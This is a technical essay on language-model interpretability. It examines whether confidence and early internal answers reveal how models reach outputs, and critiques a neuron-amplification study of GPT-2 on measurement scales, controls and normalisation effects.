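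They then repeated the "Space Needle" experiment of Meng and colleagues on each set. For exact recall, restoring middle-layer feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token recovered much of the lost probability, but no single position mattered as much for heuristics. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject lowered the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesswork, but had little effect for heuristics.

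Averages can hide such differences. When the researchers averaged results over a roughly equal mix of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork, the average showed the pattern for recall, although two-thirds of the prompts did not involve it. They also trained a small classifier to use the tracing results from a single prompt to identify it as exact recall, heuristics, guesswork or ordinary text continuation. The classifier was right 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, against 25% by chance, but it labelled 52 of 250 cases of exact recall as heuristics.

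An invented person has no real citizenship, so the heuristic set contains no correct answers. The unfamiliar names may explain some of the contrast with recall. In the traces, low-probability predictions also depended more on the final position, so the comparison does not fully separate mechanism from confidence.

### The objection from calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. The objection is that if confident answers are more often right, confidence must reflect what the model knows or can do.

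Accuracy on familiar inputs is not evidence of how a model reaches its answers. Suppose the "discount" rule works on 90% of shopping problems, and a model that relies on it gives its answers a probability of 0.9. The model is perfectly calibrated on those problems, but on new problems where the rule always fails, it could be just as confident and get every answer wrong.

*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives a small example of how accuracy on familiar inputs can mislead. A model that had over-memorised its training answers beat a normally trained one on the usual wording of the GSM8K school maths problems. But it scored 1.7 percentage points lower than the normal model on average when the problems began with short, neutral introductions, such as a sentence about working through the problem together.

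A confidence score can be well calibrated without depending on what the particular model knows. A score that measures only how hard a question is can do well, because most models fail on the same obscure facts. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested this with copies of open models saved at different points in training. They selected questions that one copy answered correctly and another got wrong. A score based only on difficulty would be the same for both copies, so it could not show which one was right.

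The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance level). On *Jeopardy* questions, the probability the model Marin 8B gave its own top answer had an AUC of 0.886. This nearly matched the 0.890 of a confidence estimator that the researchers had trained on the same copies they were testing. On the questions where the copies differed, the model's probability had an AUC of 0.760 and the estimator had 0.825.

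Even 0.760 may overstate how closely the model's probabilities follow its knowledge. On a similar set of trivia questions, a score that rose with each later copy, regardless of the question, reached 0.783 because later copies are right more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that many ways of assigning confidence are equally well calibrated on one version of a model, but only some depend on that version's knowledge.

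Models in everyday use are also less well calibrated than the objection implies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are significantly worse calibrated than their base models. *CALIBER* (2026), which describes a training method that improves calibration, notes that confidence can still become unreliable when the type of task changes. Where calibration holds, a user has good reason to trust a confident answer to a similar question, but the confidence is not good evidence of how the model produced that answer.

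### Answers present before the written reasoning

Written reasoning might seem to settle the matter, since it appears to show how the model reached its answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether the answer is already present in the activations before the first step. They gave five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families yes-or-no questions of four types. For each type, they took 500 training examples and computed the difference in means between those that ended in "yes" and those that ended in "no", using the residual stream just before the reasoning began. They used the resulting direction to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, to new questions. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

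| Task | Accuracy without written reasoning (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | AUC of the early prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4 | 87.8 | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8 | 88.6 | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 77.8 | 89.0 | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4 | 89.6 | 0.878 |

The early prediction was least accurate on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. On that task, the model seems to work out more of the answer while writing.

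The researchers then added or subtracted the direction while the models wrote. This often reversed the answer, more often than adding a random direction of the same size did. In one case, a model asked about Lionel Messi wrote that he is a basketball player and drew the matching conclusion. An AI judge classified 200 reversed answers from a range of steering strengths. It found false premises in 155 of them, but the conclusion followed from those premises in only 47. In another 40, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. Many of the reversals therefore look more like damaged reasoning than a coherent defence of the new answer.

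Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two models trained to reason at length, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a software tool or reply without one. A probe predicted this decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both test sets. Steering at the strongest settings reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and the steering direction. Steering along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions.

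In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music, but under steering it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100, and did so. On one test set, two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made this model call a tool. In 53 of them, the new reasoning contained invented facts, settings or user wishes. The judges also agreed on 27 cases in which steering had stopped the model from calling a tool. They found no invented support in these, and mostly saw longer hesitation. Steering a model into a tool call may produce so much invention because the call needs specific settings.

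In both experiments the researchers kept adding the direction while the model wrote its answer, so they may have changed the final words directly, without changing an earlier decision that shaped the reasoning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the model states its answer. They also found that steering had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, even for anachronisms, where the early prediction had an AUC above 0.9. A direction can therefore predict a model's answer in advance even if the model does not depend much on that direction to produce it.

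The early answer can still change. Cox and colleagues found that replacing the written reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But substituting reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer changed between 52% and 78% of the answers about anachronisms.

### Internal confidence and confident wording

Reasoning models often keep reasoning long after they have found their answer. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examines reasoning from three 32-billion-parameter models on five sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions. In 84% to 89% of cases the model proposed only one distinct answer, yet it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average. Between proposals it often backtracked, starting the next sentence with a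 word such as "Wait" or "But".

To find an internal confidence signal, the researchers interrupted the models after a proposal and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 9. They then computed a direction by subtracting the models' mean activations for low ratings from those for high ratings. Adding this direction raised the models' ratings and made a backtracking word less likely, while subtracting it did the reverse. In Olmo 3 32B, adding it lowered the probability of such a word by 0.22, and subtracting it raised the probability by 0.36.

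A second direction, which separated final proposals from earlier ones, controlled backtracking about as well as the confidence direction but had much less effect on the ratings. Switching from subtracting it to adding it changed the ratings by at most 1.2 points on the ten-point scale, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence direction. This suggests that what makes a model stop is not simply its confidence.

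Cheng and colleagues also compared the internal signal with confident wording. Where a model had been about to backtrack, they either added a sentence that stated the answer confidently or steered the last token of the existing proposal. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Backtracking word next: confident sentence | Backtracking word next: steering | Reasoning ends soon: confident sentence | Reasoning ends soon: steering |
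|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −2.7 | −47.9 | +15.9 | +10.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −13.9 | −70.3 | +27.3 | +15.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | −31.0 | −70.8 | +44.2 | +26.2 |

Steering reduced immediate backtracking far more than the confident sentence did, but the confident sentence more often led the model to finish within 128 tokens. Much of the sentence's effect on early finishes came from repeating the answer, since a neutral sentence that repeated it raised the share of early finishes by 6 to 24 points. Replacing the original proposal with a confident one had little effect on backtracking.

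High internal confidence doesn't show that an answer came from sound reasoning. When researchers steered Olmo 3 32B towards confidence from the start, its reasoning became shorter, but its accuracy on a set of competition maths problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. In two of the three models, the confidence signal predicted when the model would stop even if its final answer was wrong. The researchers caution that steering shows how the confidence direction can affect a model, but doesn't show how much the model relies on it in ordinary use.

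### An early answer may still be a computed one

A model that settles on an answer early has not necessarily recalled it, although results in *Reasoning Theater* seem to fit that explanation. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, from the activations up to each point in its reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that mainly requires recall, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from beginning to end in 215 of 522 responses. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that often need several steps, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose gradually.

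The timing also depends on the model. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues suggest that larger models have more knowledge in their weights, but a larger model may also be able to complete more steps before writing anything. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, can add 36 and 59 within one pass through its layers.

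*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often switch to a stable, confident answer in a single step, well before they stop writing. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. This suggests that the later steps contributed little to the answer, but it doesn't show what produced the answer before the switch. A late switch doesn't prove that the model computed the answer either, because a model can recall a familiar solution one step at a time.

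One of the anachronism questions that Cox and colleagues used describes Ralph speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model is unlikely to have memorized the answer. Before writing anything, it could work out the answer by comparing the date of the battle with the date of the phone. It could also have learned that "iPhone" rarely belongs in a sentence about the Second World War. If Ralph were an actor taking a call while filming a battle scene in 2015, there would be no anachronism, but a model that relied on the word "iPhone" might still report one with the same confidence.

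## The claim that heavily engaged circuits do not respond to amplification

Akhtar's *Selective Neuron Amplification*, the source of the Socrates example, uses a model's confidence to predict how it will respond to an intervention. When Akhtar amplified chosen neurons in GPT-2, the correct answer's probability rose by a large percentage on tasks where it had been low, but hardly at all where it had been high. Akhtar attributes this difference to saturation. On this view, a high probability means that the responsible circuit is already heavily engaged, so strengthening it further has little effect on the output.

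### Amplifying neurons on twelve tasks

To find the neurons for a task, Akhtar compared activations on the task's prompts with activations on neutral text and chose the neurons with the largest differences. For arithmetic, these neurons responded much more strongly to prompts like "47 + 83 =" than to ordinary prose. Akhtar then multiplied their activations by a constant, usually 2 to 3, while the model ran, without changing any weights.

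The study covers 24,192 such runs on the small and mid-sized GPT-2 models, varying the layer, the number of neurons and the multiplier. Its twelve tasks come from arithmetic, poetry, coding and logic. For each task, Akhtar measured the probability of the correct next token before amplification (the baseline) and the percentage by which amplification raised it. Akhtar then sorted the tasks into three zones.

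| Baseline probability of the correct token | Tasks | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.07 | Arithmetic, harder poetry | 27.85% |
| 0.07 to 0.10 | None | – |
| Above 0.10 | Logic, coding, easy poetry | Single digits (logic 6.8%, coding 3.2%) |

Across the twelve tasks, the rank correlation between baseline and gain was −0.762 (p = 0.004). The linear correlation was weaker, at −0.503, and not statistically significant (p = 0.095).

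Akhtar's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The probability of the correct token shows how strongly the model has engaged the circuit for the task.
2. Amplification helps much less when this probability is already high.
3. The gains come from strengthening the circuit that works out the answer.
4. Therefore, heavily engaged circuits respond little because they are saturated.

### A low probability is not the same as uncertainty

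Akhtar says amplification helps mainly when the model is uncertain, but the twelve-task experiment measured only the probability of the correct token. Suppose GPT-2 gives "130" a probability of 0.01 after "47 + 83 =". It may have spread the rest over hundreds of numbers, or it may have put 0.9 on "120". Akhtar classifies both cases as low confidence, although in the second the model is confident in a wrong answer. Poetry is even harder to interpret because a line of verse has many good continuations. The one on Akhtar's list could have a probability of 0.06 even if the model handles the poem well.

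Akhtar also infers from an answer's high probability that the circuit producing it is heavily engaged. A direct test would check whether the chosen neurons are more active on high-baseline tasks than on low-baseline ones.

If a circuit's neurons are more active on tasks that engage it heavily, the same multiplier should have a larger effect on those tasks, at least at first. Scaling a neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, so doubling an activation of 3 adds three times as much as doubling an activation of 1. A heavily engaged circuit can fail to respond to amplification only if something later in the network, such as layer normalisation, weakens or cancels this larger addition.

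### How much of the drop comes from using percentages

Suppose amplification raises the probability of the correct token from 0.010 to 0.0128 on one task and from 0.40 to 0.413 on another. These percentage gains are close to Akhtar's averages for the lowest zone and for coding, respectively. The last two rows of the table also start at 0.40. One uses Akhtar's average gain for logic, and the other uses a push as large as the one in the first row.

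| Before | After | Gain in percent | Gain in probability | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.0128 | 28% | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.413 | 3.2% | 0.013 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.427 | 6.8% | 0.027 | 0.11 |
| 0.40 | 0.461 | 15% | 0.061 | 0.25 |

Measured in probability, the rise from 0.40 to 0.413 is more than four times as large as the rise from 0.010 to 0.0128, but measured in log-odds it is less than a quarter as large.

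Log-odds are the better scale for comparing interventions on neurons, because components add to logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In an extreme example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), moving a prediction from 99% to 99.9999% changes its probability by less than 1 percentage point but requires raising its logit by 9.22.

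The choice of scale can also change which part of a model seems important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used patching to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. In one version of the experiment, the last token of the subject's name stood out by a ratio of 4.33 when measured by probability, but only 1.22 when measured by logit difference.

Part of the drop that Akhtar observed comes from measuring the gain as a percentage of the baseline. If amplification raises the log-odds by the same small amount δ on every task, the percentage gain is roughly δ(1 − p), where p is the baseline. The gain therefore shrinks as the baseline rises, even if no circuit is saturated. With δ = 0.25, the gain would fall from 28% at a baseline of 0.010 to 15% at a baseline of 0.40.

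Akhtar's gains for logic and coding are smaller than that. If those tasks started from 0.40, the pushes on them were only about 0.11 and 0.05, so a constant push on the correct token cannot explain the whole drop. Saturation might explain the rest, but so might a poor choice of neurons, since neurons that respond more to code than to prose may detect code without contributing much to predicting the next token.

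Constant pushes do occur with a related intervention. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would make statements typical of certain personalities, such as a psychopathic one. They varied both the number N of example answers in the prompt, up to 128, and the strength m of a steering vector for that personality. They modelled the log-odds of an answer that fits the personality as

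log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

where a, b, γ and α are constants that they estimated from the data. On data not used for the estimates, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98.

In this equation, steering of a given strength always shifts the log-odds by the same amount. But when the prompt contained many examples, the probability was near its ceiling at every steering strength, so a researcher who looked only at probabilities might conclude that steering has little effect on confident answers.

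The equation fits only a moderate range of steering strengths and describes averages over many prompts. It also doesn't apply directly to Akhtar's experiment, because steering adds the same vector on every input, while the effect of scaling a neuron depends on how active it is. But it shows that a model can appear not to respond at high probabilities even when the push hasn't weakened.

### What the correlation can show

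With a constant push, the percentage gain would fall every time the baseline rose, so the rank correlation would be exactly −1, even stronger than the −0.762 Akhtar found. Akhtar's correlation is therefore no reason to prefer saturation to a constant push. Any evidence for saturation has to come from how far the gains fall, which a rank correlation doesn't measure.

Medical statisticians object more generally to correlating a percentage change with its baseline, because the baseline appears in both quantities and can produce a correlation by arithmetic alone. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) gives an example from dentistry. In 47 treated gum lesions, the correlation between initial depth and percentage improvement was 0.354, so deeper lesions seemed to improve more. But Tu calculated that the correlation would have been 0.63 if depth had made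 no difference, so the deeper lesions had in fact improved by a smaller percentage.

Brain stimulation studies often report, much as Akhtar does, that people with the lowest baseline performance gain most. Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022), in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, generated random "before" and "after" scores for 50 imaginary people. Stimulation had no effect in these data, but the correlation between baseline and change was −0.67. Splitting the people into low and high performers also misleadingly showed significant improvement in the low group and significant decline in the high group.

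This objection matters less for Akhtar's data. These false correlations are large when the scores before and after are only loosely related, for example because each measurement contains random error. GPT-2 computes essentially the same probability whenever it receives the same prompt. The baselines also range from near zero to 0.47, while most of the gains are modest, so the probabilities before and after amplification should be closely correlated. Under Tu's approximation, the correlation to expect if baseline makes no difference to the percentage gain is

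−√((1 − r)/2)

where r is the correlation between the values before and after. This gives −0.71 when r is 0 but only −0.07 when r is 0.99. The approximation is rough for baselines as widely spread as Akhtar's, but arithmetic alone is unlikely to have produced a correlation of −0.762.

A bigger problem is that the 24,192 runs provide only twelve points for the correlation, from four domains. Arithmetic tasks all have low baselines, while logic and coding tasks have high ones. The correlation is therefore largely a comparison of arithmetic with logic and coding, which may differ in many ways besides their baselines. The data can hardly separate the effect of baseline from that of task type, although Akhtar concludes that baseline predicts the gain better.

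Akhtar nevertheless divides the variation in gains between three causes. Baseline accounts for 58%, the square of the rank correlation. Akhtar estimates that 28% comes from how concentrated the relevant circuit is and about 14% from the type of task. These figures add up to 100%, so if they are shares of the total variation, they leave nothing for chance, which is implausible with twelve tasks.

### The empty middle zone

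No task had a baseline between 0.07 and 0.10, so the behaviour in that range is a guess. Akhtar acknowledges this and suggests building tasks to fill the gap. Akhtar also suggests that GPT-2's skills may naturally divide into weak and strong ones, but twelve tasks chosen from four domains could easily leave a gap by chance.

Akhtar set the boundary of the lowest zone partly from the results. The initial threshold of 0.05 would have excluded medium and hard poetry, which had baselines of 0.066 and 0.063. Because amplification improved these tasks by 11% to 70%, Akhtar raised the threshold to 0.07 to group them with the other tasks that had large gains. The contrast between the zones is therefore not an independent test of the threshold.

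Poetry is the best place to look for a real threshold, because it is the only domain with tasks on both sides of the gap. A constant push of 0.25 would raise the probability by 26% for medium poetry and 23% for easy poetry, which has a baseline of 0.152. Those increases are so close that a sharp drop in the measured response from medium to easy poetry would be hard to explain by the use of percentages. Akhtar describes the difference only as noticeable, and notes that easy poetry behaves more like a transitional case than most other high-baseline tasks do.

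### Raising the right answer along with the wrong ones

Neurons that respond to "47 + 83 =" may raise the probability of every number. If they do, the right number becomes more likely too, but the model is no better at adding.

Suppose GPT-2 gives numbers a total probability of 0.50, including 0.010 for the right one, and amplification adds 0.58 to every number's logit. The total rises to 0.64, and the right number's probability rises to 0.0128, a gain of 28%. Every wrong number also gains 28%, so the right one still has only a fiftieth of the total.

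On a logic prompt, the model might already give nouns a combined probability of 0.95 and the right noun 0.40. Adding 0.58 to the logit of every noun would raise their combined probability to 0.97 and that of the right noun to 0.409, a gain of 2.3%. The same logit increase for a whole category of words can therefore produce a large percentage gain in one case and a small one in the other, much as in Akhtar's zones, even if no circuit is saturated. Whether this happened in GPT-2 is unknown, because Akhtar tracked only the correct token in these tasks.

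Measuring the logits of wrong answers too would show whether amplification improves addition or just makes all numbers more likely. A push that raises all numbers equally leaves the logit difference between the correct answer, "130", and "120" unchanged, while better addition should increase it. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, build such a comparison into a closely related method. They train multipliers for activations throughout a model, using prompts such as "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". Applied in one direction, the multipliers should make "Berlin" more likely than "Paris", and in the other, the reverse. A general boost to city names would not reverse the order of the two answers. The training also penalises changes to the rest of the output and the use of many multipliers.

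A second control is to amplify other neurons. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) doubled the activations of neurons that seemed to express particular facts, which raised the probability of the correct answer by 31.17% on average. Doubling the activations of neurons chosen by a simpler method lowered it by 1.27%. The gain therefore depended on the choice of neurons. Akhtar reports no comparable test with random neurons.

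Akhtar tested the arithmetic neurons on other tasks, which is the closest the study comes to a control. Akhtar reports in one place that amplifying them had almost no effect on poetry or coding, but elsewhere that it lowered the fluency of poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points. Either result is evidence that these neurons don't improve every kind of answer, but it can't distinguish better addition from a general preference for numbers, because such a preference wouldn't help with poetry.

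Even a controlled rise in probability may leave the model's answer unchanged. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, re-examined the method behind the 31.17% gain and found that its edits shifted probabilities but had limited effect on which answer the model chose. The neurons also seemed to track superficial cues, such as how often words occur together. An increase from 0.010 to 0.0128 would likewise usually leave another token more probable.

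### Classifying film reviews

Akhtar's second experiment does compare a right answer with a wrong one. Akhtar gave the mid-sized GPT-2 model 200 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The model's answer was whichever of the words "positive" and "negative" had the higher probability.

The original zones didn't work here. Both words had such low probabilities that all 200 sentences fell into the lowest zone, even when the model clearly preferred one label. Akhtar therefore measured confidence by a margin instead:

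margin = |P(positive) − P(negative)| / (P(positive) + P(negative))

The new formula also changed what confidence means. A wrong answer that the model strongly favored counted as low confidence in the twelve-task experiment, but it counts as high confidence here because the margin doesn't depend on which label is correct.

Comparing positive and negative reviews with neutral text produced two sets of neurons that overlapped by 53%. Akhtar instead compared positive reviews directly with negative ones and found ten neurons for each label in layer 21. Multiplying activations by 12 gave the best result.

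| Margin | Sentences | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 66 | 23 | 62 |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 89 | 67 | Not reported |
| Above 0.60 | 45 | 38 | 38 |

Two further samples gave similar results for the uncertain sentences, with rises from 21 to 63 out of 66 and from 21 to 51 out of 61. Accuracy on the confident sentences did not change in any of the 60 configurations Akhtar tried. Akhtar writes that this "proves saturation is mechanical, not incidental".

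A constant push could have the same effect. If the model had to choose between just the two labels, its log-odds for the one it prefers would be

ln((1 + margin)/(1 − margin))

The gap in log-odds between the two labels is 0.62 for a margin of 0.30 and 1.39 for a margin of 0.60. A push of 1 towards the correct label would therefore reverse every mistake in the uncertain group and none in the confident group, even if the neurons were equally effective in both.

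The confident group also had little room to improve. For each sentence, Akhtar amplified the neurons for its true label. The model had already classified 38 of the 45 confident sentences correctly, so amplification could raise the score only by correcting the other seven. In each of those, the wrong label was ahead by more than 1.39.

Even if the push on those seven sentences was weak, heavy engagement is an unlikely reason. The amplified neurons belonged to the label that the model had confidently rejected, so they may have been barely active, and multiplying a tiny activation by 12 can still leave it small. The intervention would then have failed because the neurons' activation was too low, which is the opposite of Akhtar's explanation.

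The gain on uncertain sentences is just as hard to interpret, because the experiment used the correct label to choose which neurons to amplify. Amplifying "positive" neurons for positive reviews and "negative" neurons for negative ones shows that these neurons can shift the model's choice, but not that GPT-2 could already tell the reviews apart. Someone classifying a new review would have to know the right label before choosing which neurons to amplify.

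The size of the multiplier matters too. Of the 43 mistakes in the uncertain group, amplification corrected a net 1 when Akhtar doubled the activations, 12 at a multiplier of 6, 32 at 10 and 39 at 12. Akhtar says this curve looks more like crossing a decision boundary than a smooth rise in probability. This pattern would be expected if stronger amplification reversed the answers with the narrowest margins first, since accuracy changes only when an answer does.

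Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem in an experiment where the mid-sized GPT-2 had to name the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. When they patched different layers, the rank of the correct answer jumped at around layer 15 but did not reflect the other changes in the logit difference. In the film-review experiment, the average change in log-odds between the two labels would show directly whether the push was weaker on sentences the model was confident about.

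Results for the middle group after amplification would also help, but Akhtar's tables don't include them. The model made 22 mistakes in that group, and a constant push of 1 should correct those with a margin of up to 0.46 and leave the rest.

Multiplying by 12 adds eleven times a neuron's normal contribution to the stream. Akhtar says the task needs such a large multiplier because the right label has to beat a competitor, and acknowledges that the multiplier's side effects are untested. Strengthening a neuron this much may be more like steering towards a label than restoring a circuit to its normal strength.

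The uncertain group's starting accuracy is also puzzling. GPT-2 got only 23 of the 66 sentences right, about 2.5 standard errors below the 33 expected from guessing.

One possible explanation is that GPT-2 is biased towards one label regardless of the review. If it is biased towards "positive", positive reviews get large margins, while many mildly negative ones fall just on the wrong side of the boundary. The uncertain group then consists mostly of negative reviews that the model labels positive. Correcting the bias would fix many of these mistakes, so they wouldn't necessarily mean that the circuit for judging sentiment is underactive. Counting how many of the 43 mistakes were on negative reviews would test this explanation.

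### Competence and pattern

Akhtar concedes that the method cannot distinguish a genuine capability from a learned surface pattern: "Both look the same from the outside." The main example is logic, which had high baselines and small gains from amplification, but Akhtar suspects that GPT-2 was reproducing familiar forms of argument. If so, a weak response to amplification is not evidence that a model can reason.

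Akhtar goes further and claims that a saturated circuit responds to amplification in the same way whether it retrieves familiar patterns or has a real ability. Testing this would require high-baseline tasks of both kinds and a way to tell them apart without amplification, such as substituting invented names or changing a premise. Akhtar's experiments include no such test. Akhtar also describes code completion, the other domain with consistently high baselines, as largely a matter of surface patterns, such as closing brackets. The study therefore has no clear example of real competence at a high baseline to compare with the patterns.

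## Why a confident output might resist amplification

Akhtar's experiments don't settle whether something inside GPT-2 weakens amplification when the model already gives the right answer a high probability. The same increase in log-odds can raise a probability less when it is already high, so a cause inside the network would have to reduce how much the same amplification adds to the log-odds.

A model's prior certainty can greatly affect how many answers steering changes, even if the steering itself never weakens. In the personality experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, the fitted equation also predicted how many example answers a prompt needed before the model became more likely than not to answer in character. The predicted and observed turning points had a correlation of 0.97. The log-odds are zero at the turning point, so a small change in steering strength reverses many answers there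 and almost none far from it.

Four mechanisms could weaken the effect of amplifying a component. Normalisation can scale down the extra contribution, certain neurons can lower the model's confidence in every answer, later components can counteract the change, or the amplified component may already be having its full effect. Most of the evidence for the first three comes from experiments that removed or replaced components, so applying it to amplification takes some inference.

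### Normalisation

Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Suppose the stream has only two parts, 1 and 3, and the first part supports the answer a researcher wants to amplify. The length of this vector is √(1² + 3²) = 3.16, so the first part becomes 0.316 after normalisation. If the parts are 3 and 1 instead, the first part becomes 0.949. The table shows what happens when the researcher doubles the first part in each case.

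| Parts before | Parts after | Normalised first part | First part minus second, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 0.316 → 0.555 | −0.632 → −0.277 |
| 3 and 1 | 6 and 1 | 0.949 → 0.986 | 0.632 → 0.822 |

Doubling the 3 adds more to the stream than doubling the 1, but after normalisation the 3 gains less than a sixth as much as the 1 does. The contrast is milder for the difference between the two parts, which plays the role of a logit difference. Doubling the 3 widens that difference by 0.190, while doubling the 1 narrows it by 0.355. Amplifying a part that already dominates mostly shrinks its competitor, so a researcher who tracks only the right answer's logit will overestimate the saturation.

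Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived a formula for the effect of the final normalisation when a researcher changes one attention head. If S is the number that the normalisation divides by before the change and S′ the number afterwards, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

The logit here is measured relative to the average logit, and a head's direct contribution is what it adds to that logit, excluding effects through later components. Suppose an answer has a logit of 10, a head directly contributes 0.5 of that, and removing the head shrinks the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5.

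The same arithmetic should apply in reverse to amplification. If doubling the head adds 0.5 and lengthens the stream so that S/S′ is 0.98, a starting logit of 10 rises by only −0.20 + 0.49 = 0.29, and a starting logit of 20 rises by −0.40 + 0.49 = 0.09. The loss grows with the answer's starting logit, as an explanation of saturation requires. The formula also holds for an answer's lead over a rival, but that lead is usually smaller than the full logit, so normalisation reduces it less.

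How much normalisation matters in practice seems to depend on the intervention. Rushing and Nanda estimated that it accounts for possibly 30% of the compensation after a head is removed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put the figure at 4.5% at most in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. But they replaced an activation with its value on a contrasting prompt, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas removing a component tends to.

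Normalisation also limits what very strong steering can achieve. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that as the strength of a steering vector v grows, the normalised residual stream approaches the normalised v, so in the limit the logits no longer depend on the prompt. In experiments on models of many sizes, the loss on ordinary text levelled off at high strengths, as this result predicts.

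As steering gets stronger, most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall before the plateau, because a few tokens closely tied to the vector keep gaining at the expense of the rest. When the researchers steered strongly towards joy, the most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter". The strength at which a token peaks varies with the prompt. A researcher who tries only one strength may therefore see no gain because the right answer has already passed its peak, rather than because the circuit is saturated. Trying several strengths would reveal this.

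To test whether normalisation makes a confident answer resist amplification, a researcher can amplify the component while holding the normalisation's divisor at its original value. If normalisation is responsible, the missing gain in log-odds should appear.

### Neurons that lower confidence in every answer

Some neurons use normalisation to control confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, named after entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. These neurons sit in the final layer and have unusually large writing vectors. In GPT-2 Small, the vectors lie almost entirely along about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions, which have almost no direct effect on the final readout.

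An entropy neuron has little direct effect on the logits. It increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink in proportion. As with temperature scaling, this lowers the top token's probability without changing the tokens' ranking.

Stolfo and colleagues checked this by setting a neuron's activation to its average, first letting the normalisation adjust and then holding its divisor fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two versions affected the model's loss about equally. For six entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The researchers found entropy neurons in models from several families, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

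The most relevant experiment uses repeated text. Researchers gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by a second copy of itself. On the second copy, the model can use its induction heads to predict each token by copying, and it becomes very confident. When the researchers capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, which shows that the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. Disabling three induction heads brought the neuron's activation close to its level on the first copy, so the heads that make the model confident also drive a neuron that limits that confidence.

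This arrangement could make a confident answer resist amplification. Strengthening the induction heads should raise the right token's logit, but it should also activate the entropy neuron more strongly, and that neuron shrinks every logit. Stolfo and colleagues only disabled the heads, so it is unknown whether amplifying them has this effect. Not all entropy neurons lower confidence in this setting, since restraining two others raised the entropy slightly.

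If entropy neurons are the cause, amplification should leave the order of the candidate answers unchanged, and holding these neurons at their original activations should restore the gain. Holding them fixed would make little difference if ordinary normalisation is the cause, because the amplified component itself increases the norm of the residual stream.

### Later components that push back

An amplified signal also has to pass through later heads and neurons, which may cancel part of it. Wang and colleagues found this kind of compensation in 2022. When they removed heads that GPT-2 Small uses to supply a person's name, other heads that had contributed little partly replaced them.

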